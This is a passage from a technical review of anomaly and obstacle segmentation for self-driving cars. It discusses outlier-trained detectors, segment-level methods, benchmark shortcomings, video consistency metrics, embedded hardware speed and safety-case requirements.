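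Outlier training looks more useful when the two networks are compared at about the same number of false detections. The original network misses 435 objects with 280 false detections. With 290 false detections, the outlier-trained network misses 308 objects, about 30% fewer.

These counts are probably optimistic for new roads. Chan and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on detections from the Lost and Found test images, classifying each detection with a model fitted to all the others. Many of those images show nearly the same scene, so the model used to classify a crate had often been trained on the same crate in a neighbouring frame.

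Runtas and Petković replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network of 17,176 parameters. At a threshold of 0.7, the area under the precision-recall curve for recognising real detections rose from 0.72 to 0.84, and the improvement was most noticeable for detections of very few pixels. A meta-classifier can only discard detections, so it could not recover the 879 objects that Chan and colleagues' outlier-trained network missed at that threshold.

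### The 308 missed objects

The printed F1 scores imply that the test images contain roughly 1,660 objects. The best combination misses 308 of them, almost a fifth. The outlier-trained network flagged no pixel of 191 of the missed objects. It flagged the other 117, but the meta-classifier discarded them while removing 7,778 false detections.

The 308 misses include repeat misses of the same crate, because an object counts again in every frame that shows it. A detector might miss a crate at 60 metres and find it at 40, possibly in time for the car to stop, or it might miss the crate in every frame. Chan and colleagues don't report misses by distance or by individual crate, so the counts don't show how often a car would hit something.

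An object counts as found even if only one of its pixels is flagged. One pixel may be enough to trigger braking, but it is little help in working out how far the car would have to steer to get past the object.

The remaining 290 false detections average about one every four frames, or about six per second at 25 frames per second. Many of these would be the same patch of road detected repeatedly, but a car still could not brake for every detection.

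### Working with segments and boxes

Thresholding individual pixels can also break an object into pieces. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* avoids this by comparing whole segments from SAM with two collections of examples, one of free road and one of obstacles. It describes each segment with 2,048 numbers from SAM's mask decoder and finds the five most similar examples in each collection. It then divides the average similarity to the obstacle examples by the average similarity to the road examples, and the segment counts as an obstacle if the ratio is at least 1. For example, averages of 0.82 for obstacles and 0.74 for road give a ratio of 1.11, so the segment counts as an obstacle.

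A likelihood-ratio threshold of 1 treats obstacles and free road as equally likely beforehand, though the researchers describe the method as working without a predefined threshold. If only one segment in 1,000 were an obstacle, a true likelihood ratio would have to exceed 999 for an obstacle to be the more probable explanation. The researchers accept the extra false alarms that a threshold of 1 can cause because they consider it safer to ignore how rare obstacles are.

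On Lost and Found NoKnown, 95.9% of the average predicted component lies on a real obstacle, so false alarms are rare there. The average overlap with true obstacles is only 49.7%, partly because SAM never separates some small obstacles from the road. The method also has an advantage over detectors trained on pasted objects because its collections, each with 10,000 examples from a test vehicle's recordings, include real labelled obstacles. Its scores therefore don't show how well pasted objects would work in their place.

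*Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from an anomaly map instead. Its method, S2M, turns the anomaly scores into prompts that mark the location of a possible object, and a segmentation model then outlines it. This also avoids choosing a pixel threshold, but an object with low anomaly scores may not produce a prompt.

*Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DetSeg, which draws a box around every object it can find, discards the boxes around known classes and keeps the rest as possible outliers. One version uses these boxes to remove false alarms from an existing anomaly map, such as those along the edge of a building. Another passes them to a segmentation model, which outlines the objects directly. Zhu and colleagues report reducing the FPR95 of earlier methods by up to 37.45%. However, if the detector doesn't draw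 a box around a crate, DetSeg can't keep the crate as a possible outlier.

### Why benchmark scores flatter a detector

The usual benchmarks make several of these steps easier than they would be in a car. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the test labels to set the threshold for object-level scores, but a car needs a threshold before it encounters the obstacle. The best value may also change with the weather or camera. Shoeb and colleagues point out that labelled obstacles are often too scarce to calibrate the threshold.

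The obstacle benchmarks also score results only within a predefined road area. In Chan and colleagues' counts, a flagged rubbish bin beside the road is neither a success nor a false alarm. A car has to find the road area itself, usually with another network, and errors in that area can hide obstacles or add false alarms. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses its road polygon to find the area. Shoeb and colleagues consider it an open question whether to find the road first and then anything standing on it, or to use a segmentation network that detects outliers itself.

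The obstacle test also simplifies the task by ignoring predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, so it does not penalise detectors for scattering small false alarms over the road. It can, however, penalise a detector for finding something small. With the Cityscapes camera, a piece of debris 10 cm across covers about 50 pixels at 32 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in 2.3 seconds. A correct detection of that debris from farther away would not count.

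### From one frame to the next

Tracking could remove many of the remaining errors. If a car acts only on objects detected in three consecutive frames, a false alarm that lasts for one frame has no effect. At 25 frames per second, three frames take 0.12 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than two metres. But an obstacle that flickers in and out of the anomaly map may never be detected in three frames in a row.

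*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a benchmark to measure this flicker. The benchmark combines three adapted datasets with a new one, AsRO, which has 12,480 frames from Chinese roads. Its consistency measure is the share of pixels flagged in every frame of a short clip, out of those that belong to an obstacle in every frame. Suppose an obstacle covers the same 100 pixels in two frames, and the detector flags the left 70 in one and the right 70 in the other. The detector catches 70% of the obstacle each time, but it flags only 40 of the pixels in both frames, so its consistency is 40%.

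A detector that flagged everything would score 100%, so Rai and colleagues also compute the same measure for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two scores, written VC*. If the detector in the example had a background consistency of 98%, its VC* would be 57%.

They tested 11 existing methods and two of their own. One of theirs, CC-SAM2, adapts SAM 2, a model that segments and follows objects in video. The SOS dataset in the table is a set of German road videos.

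| Detector | Input | Lost and Found VC* | Lost and Found object-level F1 | SOS VC* | AsRO VC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | Single frames | 52.11% | 44.34% | 60.21% | not listed |
| Mask2Anomaly | Single frames | 48.86% | 41.29% | 52.42% | 0.02% |
| EAM | Single frames | 49.33% | 46.67% | 43.75% | 1.62% |
| RbA | Single frames | 36.54% | 7.53% | 44.70% | not listed |
| CC-SAM2 | Video | 54.15% | 14.70% | 43.27% | 8.28% |

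The table only partly supports Rai and colleagues' conclusion that ignoring time leads to inconsistent predictions. All the detectors are inconsistent, but the largest logit, computed from each frame separately, is almost as consistent as CC-SAM2 on Lost and Found and much more consistent on SOS. Several single-frame detectors also have far better object-level scores on Lost and Found. Giving CC-SAM2 more frames didn't help either. On SOS, its AP fell from 65.29% with two frames to 16.92% with eight, perhaps because the labelled frames are about a third of a second apart.

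CC-SAM2 does best on AsRO, which has much longer sequences, but its AP there is only 2.13%. AsRO also differs from the other sets in country, camera and type of obstacle, so sequence length may not explain the low scores. The benchmark leaves out obstacles under 225 pixels in Lost and Found and SOS, and under 100 pixels in the Indian dataset.

DetSeg smooths its results across frames. It matches detections between frames using the vanishing point, where the parallel edges of a straight road appear to meet. This probably helps because stationary objects appear to move outward from that point as a car drives forward.

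### Running time on vehicle hardware

A detector also has to keep up with the camera. Based on the processing times given earlier, DenseHybrid handles about 16 frames per second on a desktop graphics card and PEBAL about 2. Hölle and colleagues report that their evidence-based module adds negligible computation, but a car would still have to run the large network that supplies the module's features.

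De Martino and colleagues measured the speed of PixOOD, an anomaly segmentation method that trains without outliers, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for vehicles and robots. They know of no earlier systematic study of speed and energy use for anomaly segmentation on embedded vehicle or railway hardware. They aimed for 25 frames per second, but the original program ran at about 4 frames per second with a small DINOv2 backbone and images reduced to 640 pixels on the longer side.

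Most of that time went into calculating anomaly scores on the main processor. De Martino and colleagues moved this step to the graphics processor and replaced the calculation with a precomputed table of 200 by 200 scores for each class. They also compiled the whole detector for the hardware and used lower-precision arithmetic. The detector then ran at 75 frames per second with 640-pixel images and 35.5 with 896-pixel images, not counting the time to load and normalise each image.

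The fast version loses detail. Reducing a Cityscapes frame from 2,048 to 640 pixels wide shrinks a 20-pixel-wide crate to about 6 pixels, less than half the width of a DINOv2 patch. De Martino and colleagues measured accuracy on Lost and Found only at full resolution, so their 87.46% AP on the road does not apply to the fast version. At 640 pixels, they report accuracy only for a railway test with artificially inserted obstacles, where AP was 39.51% and FPR95 was 37.43%.

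This shows that some anomaly detectors can run fast enough on vehicle hardware, but RbA, EAM and UNO may not be able to, since their published versions use much larger networks.

### Braking, steering or handing over

How early an alarm must come depends on what the car does in response. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 55 metres from 100 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes. With the Cityscapes camera, a crate half a metre wide is about 20 pixels across at 55 metres. If the car hands over to a driver who needs five seconds to react, it travels 139 metres at 100 km/h before the driver responds. At that distance the crate is 8 pixels wide.

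Steering requires more information, such as the object's distance, its full width and whether it might move. Shoeb and colleagues note that an animal calls for a different response than lost cargo, but an anomaly map doesn't distinguish between them. They found little research on how anomaly segmentation affects planning.

Some work tries to separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, for example, suppresses alarms about things outside the car's path. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes instructions for a fault monitor to check whether each object can influence the car's behaviour and whether the car can drive safely in its presence. In one of its examples, a pedestrian with a bright green balloon counts as an anomaly, even though "person" is a known class.

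*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a monitor that checks an object detector for mistakes, to see whether the monitor intervenes only when a mistake is hazardous. A car that stopped for every mistake might be safe but would be of little use. The paper also gives an example safety argument for approaching a stopped car. However, the monitor looks for errors in ordinary object detection, not for objects outside the known classes.

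The main safety standard for such failures is ISO 21448. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that it covers hazards that arise, even when nothing is broken, because a system's requirements are incomplete or its technology has limits. A network that labels a crate as road is one example. To meet the standard, developers must reduce the unknown hazardous situations until no unreasonable risk remains.

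Developers usually present their evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that this argument has to remain valid after deployment, so the system must detect when conditions no longer match the argument's assumptions. An anomaly detector could help with this. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a vehicle architecture in which one monitor checks how perception is functioning and another looks for anomalies.

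A safety case for a detector trained on pasted outliers would need the rates of missed obstacles and false alarms at a fixed threshold, measured over whole drives in the conditions where the car will operate. AP and FPR95 provide neither rate. No public evidence shows that a production vehicle relies on this kind of training.

Anomaly maps may be easier to use on recorded video, where a false detection wastes a reviewer's time instead of making a car brake. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) combines outlier segmentation with a model that links images and text, so that engineers can search unlabelled recordings for sequences with a particular kind of unfamiliar obstacle. Several of the researchers work at Continental, a car parts supplier.
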